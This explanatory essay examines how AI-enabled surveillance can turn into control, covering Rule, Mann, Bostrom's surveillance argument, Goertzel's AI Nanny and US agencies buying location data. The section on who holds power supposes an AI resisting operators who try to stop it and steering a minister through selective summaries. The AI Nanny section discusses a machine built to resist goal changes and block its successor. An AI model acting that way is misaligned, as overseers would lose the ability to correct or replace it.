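# Machines That Watch Everyone: How Surveillance Capacity Can Turn into Control

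## What surveillance capacity and control mean

Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of what people do and communicate. Police forces use it to catch criminals, tax offices to find undeclared income, employers to check on staff, and shops to decide which customers get which offers. For most of its history, it was limited by the number of people available to follow suspects, open letters and read files. Artificial intelligence loosens that limit. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, can read, summarise and classify messages and draw inferences from them, while other AI systems can pick out faces and number plates in video. This makes an old fear more realistic, that someone with a machine able to read every message and follow every movement in a country could use it to control what people do.

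An all-seeing monitor is a system that observes and models nearly everyone nearly all the time. Real systems fall well short of this, but it is useful as a limiting case, roughly as a frictionless surface is in physics. Much of the disagreement is about how far short a system can fall and still give its holders control.

Clarke (1988), writing for computer professionals, defined surveillance as the systematic investigation or monitoring of people's actions or communications, mainly to collect information about them. Deterring a population from some activity was only a possible secondary aim. The sociologist James Rule, whom Clarke quotes, had earlier included enforcement in the definition. He described surveillance as systematic attention to who obeys the rules, who does not, and how those who break them "can be located and sanctioned". Rule's definition fits tax offices and police files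 well, but it is awkward here because it makes punishment part of surveillance, whereas Clarke's narrower definition leaves open whether watching people leads to controlling them.

Surveillance capacity is how much a system can find out, about how many people, how fast, and how well it can act on that information. Control is the power to make people act, or not act, as the holder wishes. The ability to act on information brings surveillance capacity close to control but does not guarantee it. For example, an agency that can find any debtor within an hour may still fail to collect the debt.

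A supermarket loyalty card shows the gap between surveillance capacity and control. Suppose the card's records show that a man buys two packs of cigarettes every Friday. The supermarket's managers can see this, but they have no means of making him stop and don't want to. If his life insurer, which can raise his premium, gets the same records and he finds out, he has a reason to quit, or to pay cash at another shop. The information about his smoking hasn't changed, but the observer now wants him to behave differently and can penalise him if he doesn't, and he knows both.

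Control is also possible without surveillance. A government can close a bridge without knowing who wanted to cross. Surveillance becomes valuable when those in control want to treat people differently, for example by stopping one car and letting most of the others through.

### Rule's four measures of capacity

Rule's *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973) offers a way to compare surveillance systems by their capacity. According to Lyon's *The Electronic Eye*, Rule started from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He imagined a "total surveillance society" and argued that only a shortage of capacity kept real societies from becoming one. He measured capacity by how large a system's files are, how centralised they are, how fast information flows, and how many points of contact the system has with people.

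Two imaginary record systems show how the measures work. In the first, a town hall keeps one paper card per resident, with name, address, date of birth and trade. In the second, a national database pools phone locations, card payments, camera images and messages, and AI systems analyze all of it.

| Measure | Meaning | Paper registry | AI-read database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of files | How many people the system covers, and how much usable detail it holds on each | Medium: the whole town, four lines each | High: nearly everyone with a phone or bank card, years of detail each |
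| Centralisation | Whether data gathered in one place are available in all the others | Low: a clerk in the next town must write and ask | High, provided the records can be matched to the same person |
| Speed of flow | Time from an event to its entry in the file, and from entry to decision | Low: days or weeks | High: seconds or minutes |
| Points of contact | How often the system meets people, to gather data or to act on them | Low: births, house moves, deaths | Very high for gathering, uneven for acting |

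The database is weakest in the last cell. A payment terminal can decline a card and a station gate can stay shut, but if the holder wants someone off the street, somebody still has to go and get them. But speed and contact reinforce each other. Clarke pointed out in 1988 that an electronic card payment reveals where the customer is, so surveillance staff who receive the record immediately could be on their way before the customer leaves the checkout. Clarke also mentions a 1971 suggestion that such a payment network would make a suitable surveillance tool for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

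AI mostly increases what Rule calls the size of files, provided that only usable information counts. An agency may store a hundred million intercepted messages but have enough readers to use only a few thousand. If it uses a language model to process the rest, its files become larger in Rule's sense, even though it has collected no new messages. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) argue similarly in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that state surveillance is older than AI, but that AI sharply reduces the money and labour needed to sustain it at scale.

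In a passage that Clarke reproduces, Rule also sketched what a top score on every measure might look like. In this "central clearing house", all the major agencies would help one another without limit. Contact with one office would have the effect of contact with all of them, and no office would carry out a decision in a person's favour while that person had an open dispute with any other. Someone who contested a tax bill might then find their passport renewal, housing application and child's school place all stalled. In this picture, the agencies control people by refusing their requests rather than by using police, and they can do so because each office can see what the others see.

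### Deciding and carrying out

The clearing house example leaves open who decides what counts as a dispute. The files would be the same size whether a parliament set the rule after years of argument, with courts to hear complaints, or a president set it alone that morning.

Rule's measures lack a distinction that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into everyday life and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann gives the example of a ruler he calls the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish if the victim is nearby. Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power on paper, but they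 had trouble reaching subjects who were out of sight.

Modern democracies, by contrast, have little despotic power but great infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate an opponent at will, but the state can tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. Mann wrote in 1984 that the state also "stores and can recall immediately a massive amount of information about all of us". He called such states bureaucratic. He contrasted them with feudal states, which were weak in both powers, and imperial states such as Rome, which had only despotic power. Authoritarian states are strong in both, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to this type.

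Surveillance capacity belongs on the infrastructural side. Building more of it does not by itself free a government from elections or courts, and a good deal of loose talk about surveillance states skips over this. But Mann did not think the two powers were sealed off from each other in practice. The further a state reaches, the more binding rules it makes, and the likelier it is to hold despotic power over individuals and weak minorities, even while it stays feeble against dominant groups. His history is not very comforting either. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has swung up and down with no trend. If that pattern holds, each new swing towards despotism finds more machinery in place than the last one did. (Whether people are already unfree while a ruler leaves that machinery unused is a question about domination, that is, being subject to another's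 power to interfere at will.)

Mann suspected, however, that the Nazi and Soviet states' despotic power had reduced their reach, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, whose government had to bargain for cooperation. A state that rules without consent seems to lose some of the help on which its reach depends. Mann says only "probably", and a single wartime comparison is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that the argument about AI depends partly on why rulers need willing citizens. If they need them mainly for information and labour, machines that supply both would weaken the trade-off between despotic power and reach, but the trade-off would remain if rulers need citizens for other reasons, such as loyalty in a crisis.

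### One eye or many

In *The Surveillant Assemblage* (2000), the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argued that modern surveillance is made up of many separate systems, unlike the single system described so far. Banks, hospitals, police forces, shops and phone companies each watch for their own reasons with their own equipment. They collect separate streams of data about people, which various organisations then combine into "data doubles", records that stand in for people and that an organisation can act on without meeting anyone. Haggerty and Ericson borrowed the word "assemblage" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari to describe this loose and shifting combination. In 2025, Haggerty described the aim as getting beyond two images of surveillance, Orwell's Big Brother and the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which guards can watch any inmate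 at any moment without the inmate knowing when. He also granted that no model of surveillance is fully comprehensive.

If nobody holds all the information, nobody can use it to impose their will on everyone, and the fear of total control is unfounded. American legislators relied on similar reasoning in the 1960s. During hearings on a proposed national data centre, which the government later dropped, Representative Frank Horton said that the scattering of personal information was one of the most practical privacy safeguards then available, because retrieving the pieces was often impossible.

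However, scattering records protects people only while the records stay hard to join, and Haggerty and Ericson also described once-separate systems as converging. Clarke argued that a single data bank was no longer necessary if three conditions held: many organisations keep records on people, networks connect the records, and the records identify each person consistently. In 1988 he judged that the first two already held but the third did not, because names are ambiguous and people can forge or borrow identifying numbers. He thought that only a bodily feature that a person cannot shed would make identification consistent.

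Clarke's technical conditions need a legal or political one as well. Two databases on the same network remain separate in practice if an official needs a judge's permission to search across them. The systems are effectively centralised again, wherever the data are stored, when one party can query all of them about one identified person and act on the answer through any of them.

China is the most often cited case, and the evidence from there is mixed. *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a programme called Sharp Eyes that draws on public and private cameras and also aims to collect phone numbers, device addresses and accounts on the messaging service WeChat. To identify people, authorities combine this data with map data and send it to integration platforms, which exist in Xinjiang and at least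 four other provinces. Authorities are thus building what Clarke's third condition requires. Yet the magazine ChinaFile analysed more than 76,000 documents and found that the country's systems were neither all-seeing nor fully integrated, according to The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* (2020). ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* concludes that the system "doesn't need to work perfectly to be an effective means of control". This is plausible, and it would mean that control begins well before surveillance is all-seeing. But documents are better evidence of what officials want and have installed than of how residents respond.

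Surveillance systems can do harm even when they are not joined together. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in six countries, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese policing system. Centralised systems under security or military command often escaped formal oversight altogether. Fragmented systems escaped it because responsibility was spread over vendors, agencies and users, so no one in particular had to answer for the result. The researchers chose cases with confirmed use of AI and enough public documents in English, so the comparison shows that both patterns exist but not how common either is. It still makes Haggerty and Ericson's picture less reassuring. The absence of a Big Brother does little for a person refused a job because of a faulty record, though the employer has nothing like power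 over the whole population.

### Who holds the power

"The holder" could be a government, a company or the machine itself, and the danger differs with each.

A government can use its courts, prisons and borders to act by force on what it learns through surveillance. One office within a government may also use information against the others. In *Infinite Discretion*, an essay in Democracy Journal, Rule (2017) argued that people with access to personal data can shape governments and end careers. His example is the FBI director James Comey. During the 2016 presidential campaign, most Americans had little basis for judging how serious Hillary Clinton's use of a private e-mail server was, so any signal from Comey carried great weight. His discretion over what voters heard let him influence them without any power to command them. Rule concedes that the exact effect on the election will probably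 never be known.

A company can refuse service, set prices and decide what customers see first, though it cannot imprison anyone. Lyon observes that Orwell never conceived of a chief watcher other than the state. He also notes that a company usually wants to keep people in and channel their behaviour, whereas a police force may want to shut them out. The sociologist Gary T. Marx, in *The Iron Fist and the Velvet Glove*, warned that such gentler methods can spread through societies that remain as democratic as before, which makes them easy to miss. Company and state surveillance are also harder to tell apart when a government buys its surveillance from a vendor. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, suggest that a firm controlling AI infrastructure on which governments depend could use this position to dictate terms to them.

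In the strangest of the three cases, the machine itself holds power. Stead and Hobbs, following the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Their actors are people, such as heads of state and company leaders, who use AI as a means. The definition does not exclude a machine, but to qualify, a machine would have to pursue outcomes that its operators did not choose and keep pursuing them when they tried to stop it. That would be a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. In a milder version, the system does not resist its operators. If a minister learns about the population only through an AI system's summaries, whatever the system leaves out cannot affect the minister's decisions. The minister holds the legal power, but the system's selection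 of facts partly determines how it is used.

For any of these holders, surveillance can lead to control through several steps. The holder collects and combines records, then uses them to judge who is a threat. People who know or suspect this is happening may change their behaviour without being told to. The holder can steer other people's choices, single out individuals for coercion, and enforce rules without human officers. Later, the same holder or a successor can use the system for a purpose it was not built for. Few real cases include every step, and some steps work without the earlier ones. For example, drivers slow down for a dummy camera even though it collects no records.

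## The argument for a machine that watches everyone

Most people who write about a machine that watches everyone want to prevent one, but there is also a serious argument for building one. In the best-known version, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that a society could survive only by watching nearly everyone.

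Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks it is luck that nobody has drawn one yet. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, students would have kept rediscovering the method, and no government could have eliminated the world's supply of glass. The energy itself is cheap. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that buying the energy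 of a one-kilotonne explosion as electricity would cost around $50,000.

### From easy weapons to preventive policing

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade.

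The case for surveillance rests mainly on one kind of vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction. A weapon can create this vulnerability by being very easy to make or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could spend that year making a sufficiently lethal pathogen, one success anywhere could kill billions.

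Some people would use such a weapon even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million. The figure is a guess, though he points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, and one in a million of them is 7,700 people. If each destroyed one city, civilisation could hardly survive. Even if the guess is a hundred times too high, 77 cities would be destroyed.

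Deterrence fails against these people because it works only on those who mind the punishment. Even if police were certain to catch every attacker afterwards, the attacks would still happen. That leaves preventive policing, or stopping attacks before they happen, which would require states to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing one.

To see how good the interception would have to be, suppose that 7,700 people each make one attempt and that every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it.

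| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers who get through, on average | Deaths each must cause to kill 15 per cent of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,700 | 150,000 |
| 99 per cent | 77 | 15 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.8 | 1.5 billion |

Stopping 99 per cent of attackers might keep the world below Bostrom's threshold for devastation if each attacker had a bomb that could destroy a city, although 77 cities would still be destroyed. Even 99.99 per cent is too low if the weapon is a pathogen that can kill billions, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is still a little over half, assuming the attempts are independent.

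Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds them too weak as general solutions. Censorship only delays a discovery that others can make independently. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. He suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers an unknown weapon would require, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 per cent of the plausible range if that range covers three powers of ten, and 5 per cent if it covers six.

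The same reasoning applies to the police. Stopping half of all attackers does no more good than halving their number, so partial surveillance adds little safety against this kind of threat, and the argument therefore leads to watching everyone. Bostrom adds that the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while a reliable system would take years to build, so a state might need to have one ready before it knew of any such weapon.

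### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI systems classify what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.

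If the AI detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", large offices that operate around the clock. A human "freedom officer" there reviews the video and audio and decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest or other penalties.

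To protect the wearer, the system also automatically blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. AI systems and human overseers both monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a hundred randomly chosen citizens could instead view an anonymised clip and forward it to the authorities if at least ten vote to do so. He also says he deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

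He claims that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world output. For 7.7 billion people, that would cost about US$1.08 trillion a year. World output in 2019 was a little under US$90 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share about 1.2 per cent, slightly more than he claims. The claim holds if output is measured at purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. On that measure, world output was more than US$130 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent.

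The bigger uncertainty is the US$140, which is an assumption rather than an estimate. It comes to 1.6 cents per person per hour, and has to pay for the device, the data link, the computing and the staff. If the system employed one officer for every 1,000 people at US$20,000 a year, the officers' pay alone would take US$20 of the US$140, and with shifts, only about one officer per 5,000 people would be on duty at any moment. The budget works only if the AI sends very few feeds to humans, which is difficult when real attackers are so rare that most alarms will be false. Bostrom expects savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons to outweigh the cost if the system works as claimed.

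### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom writes in the paper's opening summary that a general capacity to handle such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which is partly why readers sometimes take the Panopticon for a recommendation. But he offers one reason in favour of surveillance, without saying whether it outweighs the reasons against. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, adding only that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

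He names several of those reasons himself. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. People who believe everything they do is recorded might become guarded and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get to try an alternative.

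Bostrom also says the argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. It does not directly support policing drug use or dissent. This limit is only partly reassuring because it concerns what the authorities choose to stop, while a tag that can recognise someone assembling a weapon can also record whom they meet and what they say.

Surveillance of citizens does little when the danger comes from states. If two nuclear powers could each wipe out the other's weapons by striking first, each would have a reason to attack before the other did, and knowing what its own citizens were doing wouldn't remove that reason. Bostrom grants that surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but thinks it could just as easily make matters worse. The bloodiest wars between states relied on states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, the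 reach into society that Mann called infrastructural power.

For this kind of danger, Bostrom looks to stronger global governance. He thinks the easy-weapon case may require it too, since someone could make the pathogen in a country that refused to monitor its people. In that case, he writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to opt out. His argument about lone attackers therefore leads to an authority that can overrule governments, and such an authority would be a single point of failure.

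### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writing that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that nuclear bombs and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

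The best reply is that a black ball need not follow a trend. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of bomb sizes up to 1944. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the American armed forces, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, Hanson's point affects how much weight the argument deserves. If that depends on how probable the hypothesis is, evidence that lone attackers had grown steadily deadlier over a century would make the argument much stronger, but nobody has shown that they have.

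That probability is hard to estimate. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. No ordinary experiment can decide between them. Someone could refute the friendly hypothesis by inventing a cheap doomsday device, but even this would not prove that the disaster had been close to inevitable. Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously because fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons would all have been hard to foresee before people knew about them.

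He also notes that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant walls, and a pathogen does less in a population with immunity. This suggests that better defences could be an alternative to surveillance. Cheap vaccines and protective equipment, for example, might stop an engineered disease.

Bostrom can answer that he means cases where those defences fail or come too late. That is correct, but it leaves anyone who wants to build the Panopticon now with the heavy burden of showing that such a case is likely. He thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, tracking of key materials, and a small number of closely monitored suppliers of DNA synthesis. Watching some laboratories and their suppliers is far less intrusive than watching billions of people.

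Hanson also worries that reasoning from very unlikely catastrophes makes bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For any extreme scenario that calls for more government, someone can offer another that calls for less, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. He also complains that Bostrom looks harder for new advantages of strong governance than for new disadvantages. Bostrom's defence is that the familiar dangers already get plenty of attention and that he wanted to add a neglected consideration. This is fair enough for a philosophy paper, but a government that had to decide would still need to weigh the disadvantages.

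### Maps, motives and the people in charge

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention too much like a lottery. A car mechanic knows how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail, so they don't inspect parts at random. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in a similar way, showing which lead to which, so that societies can identify dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. Bostrom already recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but he says little about how to tell them apart.

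A map would help most with dangers close to existing knowledge. It would help less with a surprise like the chain reaction, since Szilard had his idea after reading that Ernest Rutherford, one of the leading physicists of the time, had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". A good map would also be dangerous. The more precisely it marks the easy ways to kill millions, the more useful it is to someone who wants to do so. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk in this way, so the map would have to be guarded.

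Ćirković's second proposal is that totalitarianism produces a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want destruction. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could create a vicious circle, in which harsher control makes more people want to destroy everything, which in turn justifies harsher control.

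A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no measurements. Also, if halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. But if oppression made the group ten times bigger, the police would have to let through a tenth as large a share of attackers to keep the risk the same. The objection is therefore most serious for a harsh system that stops most attackers but is not close to perfect, which is the kind a real government would probably get.

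Even a government with perfect information might not use it to protect people. Governments have caused some of history's worst mass deaths inside their own borders, and they often leave much easier problems unsolved when solving them would hurt a powerful group. A regime that depended on staying ahead of its subjects would also have a motive to develop dangerous weapons for itself. The argument for preventive policing shows at most that a state would need the power to watch everyone, not that it would use that power for the intended purpose.

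Bostrom's best answer is that if a weapon of this kind appears, frightened governments may build universal surveillance anyway, in a hurry and with few safeguards. He imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A careful project begun in calmer times might prevent this, for example by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system can operate. He admits that further study is needed on whether anyone could achieve such a design in practice.

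Nielsen is somewhat more hopeful. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet technology companies and the American National Security Agency seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning systems with very strong guarantees of suppressing catastrophic risks while preserving people's liberties. The comparison with Apple is limited, as he recognises, because Apple has no power of life and death over its customers, whereas the officers in the Panopticon can send the police.

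### The AI Nanny

In the Panopticon, AI systems sort the feeds and people decide how to respond. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), had already proposed letting the machine decide as well. His "AI Nanny" would be an artificial general intelligence, a system able to reason across all subjects, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would draw on worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, control a large force of robots, and connect to factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

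Goertzel wants this machine to protect humanity while people work out how to handle the Singularity, the point at which far more intelligent machines transform the world. Its goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity and preventing technologies that threaten its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly raising its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. In the abstract of a later journal paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he also allows for a version that prevents the Singularity forever.

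Goertzel's case has five premises: nobody can practically halt technological progress; progress lets individuals do more damage with fewer resources; humans are losing the ability to monitor that progress; an AI Nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would reliably bring about a good Singularity; and permanent limits on technology are undesirable. Hanson's demand for data is a stronger objection to Goertzel than to Bostrom, because Goertzel asserts that destruction is already becoming easier, while Bostrom's argument requires only that one terrible discovery be possible.

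The main dispute is whether a Nanny is easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping a machine's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, which the Nanny wouldn't do. Even without that problem, the designers would still have to specify what counts as a threatening technology, or what most people would oppose if they knew about it, and Goertzel concedes that there is no perfect way to specify such goals. As a safeguard, he would make the machine open to suggestions that it has misinterpreted its goals, though he accepts that it might misinterpret this instruction too.

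The handover is also difficult because people would have to research and test a more intelligent successor under the Nanny's supervision, and such a successor is the kind of technology that could threaten the Nanny's control. If the Nanny blocks that work, its temporary rule has no obvious end.

Goertzel calls the idea odious and says that much of his own personality rebels against it. He argues that it may still be better than the realistic alternatives, which is also how he defends government. But voters or a new government could at least try to dismiss the officers who run the Panopticon, whereas the Nanny's designers would have built it to resist changes to its goals. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody finds a fatal flaw shortly after the machine starts running, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

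## How scattered records become knowledge of each person

Bostrom's freedom tag would record everyone directly. Governments and companies today rely mostly on records that people leave behind for other reasons, such as phone locations, card payments and forum posts. Someone has to collect these records, join the ones that belong to the same person, work out who that person is, and infer what the records don't state. All of this used to take a lot of labour.

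### Labour as the old limit

East Germany's Stasi shows how much information a determined state could collect by hand. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts its unofficial informers at around 1 per cent of the population in the 1980s. These were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. In 1989 the Stasi also had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and it left behind some 111 kilometres of files. Counting both groups, roughly one East German in 65 worked for it in some way, but most of what the rest of the population did and said still never reached a file.

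Following a single suspect was expensive even for a rich country. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to track one person's movements around the clock.

| Method | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
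| Phone location from the carrier | $30–$125 | $30–$2,800 | $0.04–$4.17 |

Tracking someone with the GPS device costs so little because agents work only when they install and remove it. The figures leave out the price of equipment and the cost of going through the data afterwards. GPS made the drivers unnecessary, but somebody still had to look at four weeks of movements and decide what they meant.

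Language models cut that second cost, at least for text. Suppose a person sends and receives 100 short messages a day, averaging 15 words, and 20 e-mails of 100 words each. That makes 3,500 words a day, or about 1.3 million a year. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and a year of these messages comes to about 1.7 million tokens. In early 2026 Google charged $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written for Gemini 3 Flash, one of its cheaper models. At those prices, reading the whole year's messages would cost 85 cents, and writing a short note about each day would add 22 cents. The same work would cost about $4.30 with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, at $2 and $12 per million.

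A person reading 250 words a minute would need 85 hours, which would cost roughly $4,250 at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assume for an FBI agent. Covering all 16.4 million East Germans this way would take about 700,000 full-time readers, nearly eight times the Stasi's paid staff. Using the cheaper model instead would cost less than $18 million a year.

This rough estimate leaves out the cost of intercepting the messages, getting past encryption, storing everything and paying people to act on the results. A model that reread old messages to understand new ones would also cost several times more. But even if the true price were ten times higher, most governments could afford it, and would have more trouble getting hold of the messages.

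### Buying what a warrant would otherwise protect

One way to get records is to buy them. Data brokers collect location and browsing data from phone apps and web browsers, mostly to sell to advertisers. According to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026), they also sell to American police departments and federal agencies. A 2015 change in the law was meant to stop federal agencies from collecting data on citizens in bulk, but some agencies found they could buy it instead.

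American intelligence agencies were already buying data about people by 2022. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher describe a report from that year by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It found that they regarded purchased data as "publicly available information", which they could acquire and analyse without a search warrant. The report also warned that such data can reveal intimate details of people's lives.

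In the best-documented case, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of smartphone location data from around the world. Its staff moved the American data into a separate database and needed approval from lawyers, an oversight office and senior leaders to search it. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data* reports that staff received this permission five times in two and a half years. An agency can evidently hold such data and rarely use it, but the DIA set these rules itself, and a later director could loosen them.

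Other agencies have disclosed less. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel declined, saying that the bureau buys commercial information lawfully and had gained valuable intelligence from it. A spokesperson then told the news site FedScoop that Patel had not said the FBI was buying Americans' location data (*Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI*). In September 2026 the intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data buying, with some figures on how much sensitive data they buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

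Senator Tom Cotton argued at the same hearing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it too, especially if it helps to find a child molester or a cartel leader. His argument is strongest for a search about one suspect and weaker for standing collection on millions of people, because the FBI, unlike most private buyers, can arrest people based on what it buys.

American constitutional law now protects phone location records fairly well when the state demands them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that obtaining a phone's location history from the carrier is a search, which generally requires a warrant. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to location records held by Google. Police investigating a robbery had asked Google about every phone within 150 metres of a credit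 union around the time of the crime. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store the data, and that a short period of tracking didn't count. The Court rejected both arguments in a 6–3 decision, but police can still obtain such records with a valid warrant (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

*Chatrie* concerned records that police had demanded from Google, so it did not settle whether buying similar records is also a search. Opponents of such purchases can cite its reasoning, under which people keep a privacy interest in their movements even when a company holds the records. The government can reply that a purchase is different because the company sells the records willingly. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for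 purchased data.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. Wyden and others have proposed banning the government from buying sensitive data that it would otherwise need legal process to obtain. However, according to *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026), the main proposal in late April 2026 for renewing Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, contained no warrant requirement. Sherman wrote in November that many agencies were buying from brokers. So agencies treat the purchases as lawful in practice, and the constitutional question remains open.

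### From a nameless phone to a person

Records are easy to join when they share a key, such as a phone number, a number plate or the advertising identifier that a phone passes to its apps. New York's police have joined records across the city through their Domain Awareness System, which, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, brings more than 18,000 cameras, number-plate readers and criminal-justice databases onto one platform.

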